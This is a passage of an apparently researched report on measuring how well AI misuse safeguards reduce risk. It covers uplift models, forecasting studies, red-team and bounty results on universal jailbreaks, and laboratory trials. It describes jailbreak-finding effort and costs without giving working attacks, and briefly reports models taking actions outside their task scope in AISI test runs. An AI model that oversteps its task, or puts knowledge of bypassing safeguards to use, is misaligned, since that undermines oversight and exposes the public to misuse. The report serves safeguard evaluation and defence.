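The half-week row shows what happens if someone finds and shares a way around the safeguards. The safeguards still run, but they lose seven-eighths of their effect. A developer with a limit of $100 million a year could have released the assistant based on the 4-week figure and would now be at more than twice that limit.

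In the last two rows, attackers with 6 weeks do better without the assistant, so the table assumes they don't use it. The paper's shift equation doesn't allow for that choice. Taken literally, it would give a 6-week attacker who faces 8 weeks of evasion no chance of success, although the same person has a 0.5% chance unaided.

In the model, the safeguards at 4 weeks remove 59% of the risk that an unprotected deployment would have added. This share doesn't depend on the number of attempts (a) or the damage per success (D), because both cancel out. A developer who only wants to compare two safeguards on the same pathway can therefore ignore a and D, which are the hardest inputs to estimate, but one deciding whether to deploy needs both.

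A safeguard's effect depends on whether attackers must evade it once or repeatedly, as well as on how long evasion takes. Suppose each week of useful help requires another week of evasion, instead of a single 4-week delay at the start. An attacker prepared to spend 12 weeks then has a 2% chance of success, compared with 2.7% under the single delay. For an attacker prepared to spend a year, the chance is about 9% with repeated evasion and 16% with the single delay. A safeguard that attackers need to beat only once does little against the most persistent of them, which is a reason for red teams to record how evasion time grows with each further request as well as how long the first success took.

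### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list the assumptions on which the calculation rests:

1. Novices can cause large-scale harm on this pathway only by spending at least two weeks on it.
2. A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant.
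6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The authors acknowledge that some of these are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The second and fourth look the most doubtful. If a capable assistant makes the project seem feasible to people who would never have considered it otherwise, the number of attempts rises. If attempts rise from 10 to 15 a year once the protected assistant is on sale, the residual uplift in the example grows from 0.092 to 0.175, even though the safeguards work exactly as before.

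Conservative assumptions also have drawbacks. If a developer overstates each of six multiplied inputs by 50%, the result is more than 11 times the true value, and the developer either withholds a useful product or stops trusting its own model. Clymer and colleagues warn of "crying wolf" for this reason. They call their work a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but advise caution whenever a safety case depends heavily on the model's details.

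The model can also help a developer decide how quickly it needs to react to a new bypass. Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which attempts begin at random times and a bypass that works on every request suddenly becomes available. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold, so its one-month limit for fixing problems would be fast enough. It took that long because most attackers still had weeks of work left when the bypass appeared. The simulation also assumes that the bypass doesn't prompt anyone new to start an attempt, and it doesn't show that one month is fast enough for pathways where a few answers are enough to do harm within days.

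### Models of cyber misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger set of models, built at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. The models cover nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by top-tier state agencies. In each scenario, annual harm is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

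An attack succeeds only if all its steps work, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. Small improvements to each step therefore compound quickly. An attack with five steps that each work half the time succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each step to 60%, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time, or 2.5 times as often. An expert who overestimates each step's chance by a fifth will likewise overestimate this attack's chance of success by a factor of 2.5.

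Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, to connect the models to test results. They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a task of a given difficulty. No data exist on that relationship. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study from the same research programme, defends relying on expert judgement by noting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants.

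The nuclear industry has far more specialists to ask. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for up to 50 quantities. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and answered again. The exercise covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms.

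For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. On the one scenario where a comparison was possible, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. When the estimates were multiplied together, the resulting figures for the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows whether the human or model estimates were closer to the truth, but human experts might have given much higher figures for the other eight scenarios.

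In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised expected harm. Expected harm fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The rest of the drop looks like an artefact of simulated estimates whose ranges were too narrow. If a ransom is $1 million nineteen times out of twenty and $100 million otherwise, the average is about $6 million. An estimator that gives a narrow range around the usual payment would put the average near $1 million, and expected harm would appear to drop by more than 80% with no change in the attackers' behaviour. Murray and colleagues found this kind of narrowing in their simulated estimates. They call their numbers illustrative and advise against using the exact values for decisions.

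The models contain no safeguards, which is a more basic gap when judging a safety mechanism. Murray and colleagues criticise developers' usual policies because testing for capabilities doesn't show how much the resulting mitigations reduce risk, but their own models don't yet show this either. The researchers assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, on the grounds that determined people can currently get past most protections, and they leave out how defenders might respond. The models therefore estimate R(pre) − R(none), the risk that an unprotected deployment would add.

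They suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. Unlike the uplift model, a single factor would not show how the safeguard's effect depends on the time an attacker spends. In the worked example above, a safeguard that takes 4 weeks to evade leaves a 6-week attacker with a third of the chance of success that an unprotected assistant would give, a 12-week attacker with two-thirds and a year-long attacker with more than nine-tenths. If the attackers who spend the most time also do the most damage, an average over all attackers would make the safeguard look better than it is.

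Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) account for safeguards in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, where they want to convert different companies' danger thresholds into a common unit. They calculate the expected harm on each pathway as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance of success and h is the harm per success. They then multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for a public service, less than 1 for access limited to vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 for open weights.

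Most technical safeguards would affect the result through this release factor, but Anterola and colleagues report that it has the weakest evidence of any part of their model. All of its values are their own illustrative assumptions. Even the best-supported input is very uncertain. They estimate annual global cybercrime losses at about $500 billion, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If AI raised cybercrime by 1%, the added harm would be $5 billion a year using the first figure and $166 million using the second. Anterola and colleagues have good reasons to prefer the first, since most victims never report a loss to the FBI, but a company that wanted a low estimate could cite the official figure.

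### A model of biological risk

When Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any numerical estimate. Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, had already published one in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), for the yearly chance that an individual or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. His model has six parameters: how many people have relevant training, what share of them could succeed in the laboratory, what share would be stopped, what share would try, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die.

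He considered a future AI system that passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it enables a further 10% of people with a science degree to carry out the laboratory work, and a panel of experts rates its help with planning as satisfactory. He estimated that, without mitigations, such a system would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower estimates of the chance, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

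Righetti's 90% ranges are wide, running from 0.02% to 1.4% before the AI system and from 0.15% to 13% after it. Their overlap is weaker evidence against an effect than it might seem, because both estimates share the same uncertain values for the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and the number of deaths that follow. If his death toll is ten times too high, both totals fall by a factor of ten and the sevenfold increase stays the same.

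Careful people disagree about whether to publish such a number. Anterola and colleagues were looking for a threshold that an auditor could enforce, and a figure with a range this wide can't serve as one. Righetti wanted to find out which assumptions drive experts' disagreements, and a rough number that others can examine in detail is more useful for that than none. However, his estimates are for risk before mitigations, so they too don't include the effect of a safeguard, which has to be worked out separately.

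### Forecasts of what safeguards would do

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the final risk directly, without building an explicit model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters who had done well in forecasting tournaments to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They gave an unconditional estimate first, then estimates under various assumptions about AI and protective measures.

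The median expert's unconditional estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% when the experts assumed that AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that a set of safeguards was in force. With R(pre) at 1.25% and R(post) at 0.4%, the mitigation effect is 0.85 percentage points, or almost 90% of the 0.95-point increase. Few published figures come this close to directly estimating the effect of safety mechanisms.

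The safeguards were a bundle of three measures. AI companies would have to keep their leading models' weights closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's refusals. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. AI developers control only the first two measures. An estimate of 0.4% for the bundle is compatible with very different beliefs about each measure, as these invented figures show.

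| What the experts might believe | Risk with AI measures only | Risk with screening only | Risk with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening does all the work | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| The AI measures do all the work | 0.4% | 1.25% | 0.4% |
| Either is enough | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Each is useless without the other | 1.25% | 1.25% | 0.4% |

An AI company that cited the 0.4% figure as evidence for its own filters would be right in the second row, badly wrong in the first and last, and right in the third only until governments made screening compulsory. The figure also depends on all the measures being in force and working, but a developer deciding on a release has to work with the screening laws that exist at the time.

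To find the residual uplift, the 0.4% risk under the full bundle should be compared with the risk in a world that has the same screening law but not the new AI capability. Comparing it with the original 0.3% would understate the uplift, because screening orders would also hinder attackers who never use an AI system. If screening alone would have cut the risk without the new AI capability from 0.3% to 0.2%, the AI would still be adding 0.2 percentage points under the full bundle, rather than 0.1.

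A conditional forecast also isn't quite a causal estimate. If major economies have all passed screening laws, governments are probably also taking pandemics more seriously in other ways, and a forecaster may sensibly lower the estimate for that reason. Some of the 0.85 points could therefore reflect those other differences rather than the effect of the safeguards.

### A survey of 27 mitigations

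Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, covered many more measures in less depth. They asked 76 experts whether each of 27 mitigations would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Support was highest for reporting incidents and sharing security information, which 70–91% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed would be effective. The range was 70–86% for risk assessments before deployment and 62–87% for independent audits before deployment.

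Support for technical safeguards was more mixed. Filtering inputs and outputs had 84% agreement for CBRN threats but as little as 51% for other risks. Only 46% agreed that harmlessness training, which teaches a model not to produce harmful content, would effectively reduce CBRN threats.

These percentages show how many experts think a measure helps, but not how much they think it helps. If all 76 expected incident reports to remove 1% of a risk, the measure would score 100%, while a measure that half of them expected to remove 80% of the risk would score 50%. Experts may agree so widely on incident reports, audits and assessments because all three produce information, and more information seems unlikely to hurt.

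Uuk and colleagues also told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. These assumptions cover much of what an evaluator of a real mechanism needs to find out. Only about 8% of the participants worked in industry, where people are most likely to know how a measure fails in practice. The survey is most useful as a list of measures to test properly and a record of what specialists believed in 2024.

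### How good the forecasters have been

The epidemic forecasts are almost impossible to score. If 2028 passes without a catastrophe, that will barely favour a forecaster who said 0.3% over one who said 1.5%, because they gave that outcome probabilities of 99.7% and 98.5%. Judging the forecasters' skill requires questions that resolve sooner, and the two results available so far point in opposite directions.

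The first concerns what AI systems can do in tests. Participants in the 2025 study forecast when an AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and most expected it after 2030. By April 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so. The median expert had put the epidemic risk at 1.5% if an AI reached this level, five times the baseline. Taken at face value, the panel's answers meant that the higher figure already applied.

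The second result concerns a randomised trial in which the research group Active Site tested whether language models helped novices with laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before the outcome was known. The median prediction was that 12% of novices with only the internet would complete the three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI. The actual rates were 6.6% with only the internet and 5.2% with AI as well, and the trial found no significant benefit from AI.

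| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a hard written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner at a laboratory bench. The cyber models rely on experts to estimate the same kind of relationship, between test performance and practical help, when converting benchmark scores into attackers' chances of success. Two results in biology, from different panels, can't establish a general bias. But they are a reason to distrust any risk model whose answer depends heavily on a benchmark score until someone has tested that conversion experimentally.

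Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, were the most accurate group, and the virologists were the least accurate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats it as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate something as technical as AI's effect on one step of a cyberattack. The laboratory result is mildly encouraging on that point, but Parry and colleagues put little weight on it because the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

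When 65 of the respondents learned the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was small given that the result had surprised most of them, but it was defensible because the trial tested novices with mid-2025 models and the forecast was about 2028. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded, they put the risk at 0.7%. Such answers are worth recording because they commit people to an interpretation of the next trial before anyone knows the result.

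The medians don't show how widely individual forecasts varied. In the first round, the middle half of respondents gave answers from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Deployment risk is an expected value, which depends on the mean, not the median. If five forecasters say 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, their median is 0.3% and their mean is 2.3%, and a decision-maker who sees only the median won't know that one of them said 10%. That forecaster may be wrong, but the record ought to include the others' reasons for thinking so. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers have little guidance on how to present risk estimates so that such uncertainty stays visible. A developer that relies on a panel could at least publish the full spread of answers, along with the panel's predictions for the next experiment that could prove the panel wrong.

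## Adversarial tests of technical safeguards

In their uplift model, Clymer and colleagues use red-team tests to estimate how long attackers need to get past the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, distinguishes red teaming from benchmarks by how human experts interact with the model. A red team changes its approach when an attempt fails, instead of putting the same prompts to every model as a benchmark does.

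Red teams often look for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests to a given model. An attacker who has one can make many such requests without finding a new way past the safeguards each time.

### Five steps

AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from February 2025, gives developers five steps to follow:

1. **State the requirement.** The developer turns a rule, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a claim that its safeguards prevent such use. It names the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.
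2. **Describe the safeguards.** System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep attackers off the system altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can include red-team exercises, automated attacks and runs on existing sets of prompts.
4. **Plan reassessment.** The developer decides how it will retest after release.
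5. **Argue that the evidence suffices.** The developer explains in writing why the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it.

The AI Security Institute considers it important for third parties to collect evidence or assess the developer's evidence. It also wants developers to share the final justification with outsiders for criticism.

The first step matters a lot because a developer that writes its requirement after seeing the results can choose one it has already met. A vague requirement makes it almost as easy to claim success. Anthropic's 2025 policy asked for tests showing that attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no numerical threshold for safeguards in that policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten. If testers got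 full answers to three requests out of ten, readers could disagree about whether that was consistent or just luck. A testable requirement might be that a person with $30,000 and three months can't get useful answers to more than two of ten representative requests.

Academic work often has the same problem. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should prioritize testing against clear product safety specifications over testing against abstract ethical principles.

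The reassessment plan needs to specify events that trigger a new test, as well as dates. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) gives examples of such events, such as the developer starting to let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) or outsiders discovering a new way to circumvent safeguards.

### Who tests, and what they know

Test results can depend heavily on the testers' skill. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI ran 1,000 attacks assembled at random and 500 assembled by experts, all from the same pool of known techniques. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6%) and 385 of the expert ones (77%) met that standard. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18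 (2%) and 231 (46%).

Testers also need a reason to try hard. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards and runs a public bounty programme. The contractors earn a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the others. Bounty participants earn money only when they succeed. Nobody on the red team should own shares in the developer, because shareholders gain from a release that a successful attack might delay.

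Government testers don't have that conflict of interest. AISI has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of public money, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article. But AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so it depends on those companies' willingness to cooperate.

The red team should know at least as much about the safeguards as attackers will. If a developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch, testers who haven't seen it will know less than attackers do. Giving testers more information than attackers will have makes the test stricter, but the time testers take then understates how long an outsider would need. Clymer and colleagues also advise against training the safeguards on the red team's attempts, except through the same repair process that the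 developer uses after release. Otherwise the safeguards may end up stopping only those testers.

In a one-week test, a safeguard that takes two weeks to defeat looks the same as one that takes a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore let their red team continue for months after release and search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as attackers would.

### What exactly they test

One model can underpin many systems with different filters and different risks, as RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, notes in *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends a separate report for each major way a developer offers a model. It adds that current tests concentrate on safeguards in and around the model and do not cover controls on who gets access or monitoring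 after release.

Even a test of the right product may not cover the final version. When AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI then updated its safety system several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version held up. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI later changed. A model may also behave differently with users than it does when it recognises a test.

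Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. Their hypothetical developer repairs its safeguards every 24 hours. They assume that a real attacker can use only about three answers a day, but a tester who has found a jailbreak could work through the whole list of requests before the next repair. In the test, the developer therefore also makes a repair after every three successful requests.

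Separate tests can miss how safeguards depend on each other. The developer bans people after a filter flags their requests, so an attack that the filter doesn't flag also avoids the ban. Adding the results of a filter test and a ban test would overstate the protection. A final test with all the safeguards switched on would help catch such cases.

### What counts as success

A model may comply with a harmful request and still give an answer that is wrong or too vague to use. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could understand it.

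Testers can compare each answer with what the same model would have given without safeguards. In Anthropic's tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a language model graded the answers, and an attack counted as successful if its answer earned at least 50% of the unprotected model's score. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since nine steps out of ten could be worthless to a novice who can't work out the tenth, and a trained person might need only that tenth step. Clymer and colleagues instead score answers on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model gives).

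A test's realism also depends on whether testers already know the right answers. Real attackers don't, and they lose time when they act on a wrong answer, so the most realistic test keeps the answers secret and penalises wrong submissions. Clymer and colleagues choose a more cautious design, in which testers don't know the answers but can submit without penalty once every five minutes.

Even a good grading scheme measures only how much of the model's help gets past the safeguards. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears and for rarely measuring what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as web search.

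### Effort as the measure

Developers often test a safeguard on a fixed list of harmful prompts and report the share it blocks. Suppose two safeguards are tested on the same 1,000 prompts. The first blocks 990, but its ten misses all come from one weakness that anyone can learn to exploit within ten minutes and apply to any request. The second blocks 950, but its 50 misses are unrelated, and a skilled attacker needs 40 hours to find a reliable way around it. The first scores four percentage points higher, even though the second takes 240 times as long to defeat.

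The list also goes out of date. FAR.AI expects exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well than adapted ones, because developers fix widely known weaknesses. A high score on an old list may therefore show only that the developer has blocked the attacks on that list.

When testers make many attempts, even a low success rate can mean many successful attacks. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts to get round the safeguards of 22 models, of which over 62,000 succeeded. The safeguards blocked about 97% of attempts, yet the institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

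Block rates are useful because they are easy to calculate, can show that an update has accidentally weakened a filter, and describe reasonably well what happens to people who ask once and give up. Persistent attackers can choose what to send next, so the useful figure for them is how much time, money and skill they need to get a given amount of help. A risk model can then estimate how much harm requiring that effort prevents.

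### How long safeguards have held

AISI published its first set of such times in December 2025. Each figure is the time its experts needed to develop a universal jailbreak.

| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart; biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model; other misuse compared with biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
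| Open-weight model compared with a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row attracted the most attention. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described it as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The arithmetic is right, but the figure comes from two unnamed systems and one kind of misuse, which is among those that developers defend against most heavily. The earlier system took only ten minutes partly because a way past it was already public, whereas the testers had to invent one for the later system. Two measurements can't establish a trend, but they do show that much stronger safeguards are possible.

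A 40-fold increase in effort also doesn't mean a 40-fold reduction in risk. Seven hours is less than a day's work for an expert and would deter few people planning a project that takes months. AISI expects a novice to need far longer, but doesn't estimate how much.

The finished attacks worked almost equally well on both systems, getting answers to 98% of harmful requests on the earlier one and 89% on the later one. These success rates alone show very little of the improvement.

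The other two rows show that one good result is weak evidence about other kinds of misuse or other ways of releasing a model. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into building, testing and deploying them. A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will be better protected just because it is more capable.

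The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 is the clearest addition from 2026. It concerns cyber misuse, so it doesn't extend the biological comparison, but it falls within the range of the better 2025 results. The Indian Express reports the same figure for what appears to be the same test, and that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

### Developers' exercises and bounties

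Anthropic has run some of the largest public tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty programme in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months attacking a set of filters. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the filters were a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the result didn't show that a usable version would be as strong.

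In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more practical version of its filters to public testing for a week. About 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports that over 1,700 hours of red teaming against the later filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* produced no attack that made the model answer all eight test requests in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

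These totals may be unreliable. Participants in the latest programme reported their own development time, and people who hope for a reward may not keep accurate records. Anthropic counted attempts only from users whose requests the filters refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the free access for something else. This threshold is sensible, but it could also exclude a very skilled attacker who rarely triggered the filters.

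How the testing hours are divided among people also matters. In the first programme, 183 people spent 3,000 hours in total, an average of about 16 hours each. This kind of testing explores many ideas briefly, but it may never find an attack that takes one person several hundred hours of continuous work.

OpenAI relies more on automation. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, it reports using over 700,000 hours of GPU computing to search for universal jailbreaks, in addition to work by experts and outside testers. OpenAI also reproduces the jailbreaks that people report, fixes the weaknesses behind them, and tests again. This is a serious investment, but an evaluator also needs to know how many jailbreaks the search found, how hard they were to find near the end of the search, and whether new ones kept appearing after the fixes.

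### Results with and without mitigations

Estimating the effect of safeguards requires test results with and without them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should publish both, and illustrate this with four models that are now old. They used harmless questions to test each model's knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests to see whether the model complied.

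| Model | Correct on the knowledge test | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 look similar on compliance alone, but someone who got past o1's safeguards, or stole the model, would have a much more knowledgeable assistant. The knowledge test alone would make o1 look as dangerous as GPT-4o, although o1 refused far more often. The compliance figures come from a fixed set of requests, so they may not predict how the models would respond to others. Bowen and colleagues used the knowledge test as a substitute for testing the models without safeguards, which they could not access.

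Testing a model without its safeguards matters even if the safeguards are good, because it shows roughly what a successful attacker would get. AISI found that its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Testers leave the opposite gap when they publish only the result without safeguards. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, and nobody was defending the network during the attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the public versions have guardrails against cyberattacks. The test is strong evidence that there is a serious threat for the safeguards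 to reduce, but it doesn't measure how much they reduce it.

Outside evaluators can ask for two versions of a model. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, requests one as close as possible to the version the developer will release and another without safety filters or safety training. Tests without filters need a secure environment because removing the filters can itself be dangerous. SecurityBrief UK reports that models took actions outside the scope of their task in 10 of 122 AISI runs with internet access and no cyber misuse filters.

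Published test results should also include the safeguard's effect on harmless requests, because a filter that blocks everything would do perfectly in a red-team test but be useless. GovAI asks developers to report how often their safeguards wrongly block legitimate questions, how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do.

### When nobody breaks the safeguard

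In July 2026 FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding one for these two models at more than $14,200, compared with about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is good evidence that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist cheap, widely known attacks, which many attackers would try first.

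This is much weaker evidence that no jailbreak exists. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. FAR.AI drew its attacks from a pool of over 100 million possible combinations. If the sample was representative, about 300,000 of them could work without the test finding any. The $14,200 estimate likewise applies to one search method. An expert who charged $500 an hour and succeeded in ten hours would cost $5,000.

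FAR.AI also deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses. This matters because many published defences have failed once researchers designed tests specifically for them. The Frontier Model Forum describes measuring safeguards' resistance to novel attacks as an active area of research.

Results on the same model can therefore conflict. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any field, although AISI had developed one for cyber misuse in six hours. OpenAI's later repairs may explain the difference, or FAR.AI may not have tried AISI's kind of attack. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. AISI's testers had extensive inside information, so an ordinary attacker would probably have needed longer.

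FAR.AI treats its test as a minimum standard. A model that fails it has weaknesses that other companies already know how to fix, but a model that passes may still have others. When a red team gets past a safeguard, it proves that the version it tested can be bypassed. When it fails, the result may reflect how the test was run as well as the safeguard's strength. In November 2026 AISI reported a case in which the choice of attacks alone could undermine claims that a monitoring system was reliable.

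The longer testers try and fail to break a safeguard, the harder it is likely to be to break. But if successes come at a steady rate, 3,000 hours without one is still compatible with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. A popular product might attract 100,000 hours of attempts after release, which at that rate would produce about 100 successes.

A developer can still use such a result in a risk model if the developer states who the testers were and what they knew. Suppose ten skilled people each spend four weeks trying to defeat a safeguard and all fail. Because ten testers are a small sample, up to about a quarter of equally skilled people might still succeed in that time. Four weeks would be a cautious estimate of how long a typical novice would need, working alone with the same information, but the test would provide little evidence about a well-funded team that can work for a year.

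## Randomised trials and controlled comparisons

Red teams measure how much effort it takes to get past a safeguard. To learn whether that effort changes what people go on to achieve, researchers have to compare groups of people. The most dependable way is a *randomised controlled trial*, in which researchers choose at random who gets the thing under study.

Suppose people who choose to use an AI system succeed at a laboratory task twice as often as people who don't. The system may have helped them, or better-prepared people may be more likely to use it. If a coin toss decides who gets the system, the two groups will on average be alike in preparation and every other trait, including those nobody measured. A difference in success rates too large to be chance must come from having the system.

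An AI trial can lose the advantage of random assignment once it is under way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the comparison group may use AI anyway, that members of different groups may influence one another, and that a developer may update the model partway through. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, adds that search engines now include AI features, so a group limited to the internet may still get some AI help. When AI help reaches the comparison group, the groups become more alike and the trial understates the system's effect.

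### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. Most forecasters overestimated its result. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that model the process of making a virus but use non-hazardous materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet only. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

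In the trial, four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the rates they saw, they estimated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

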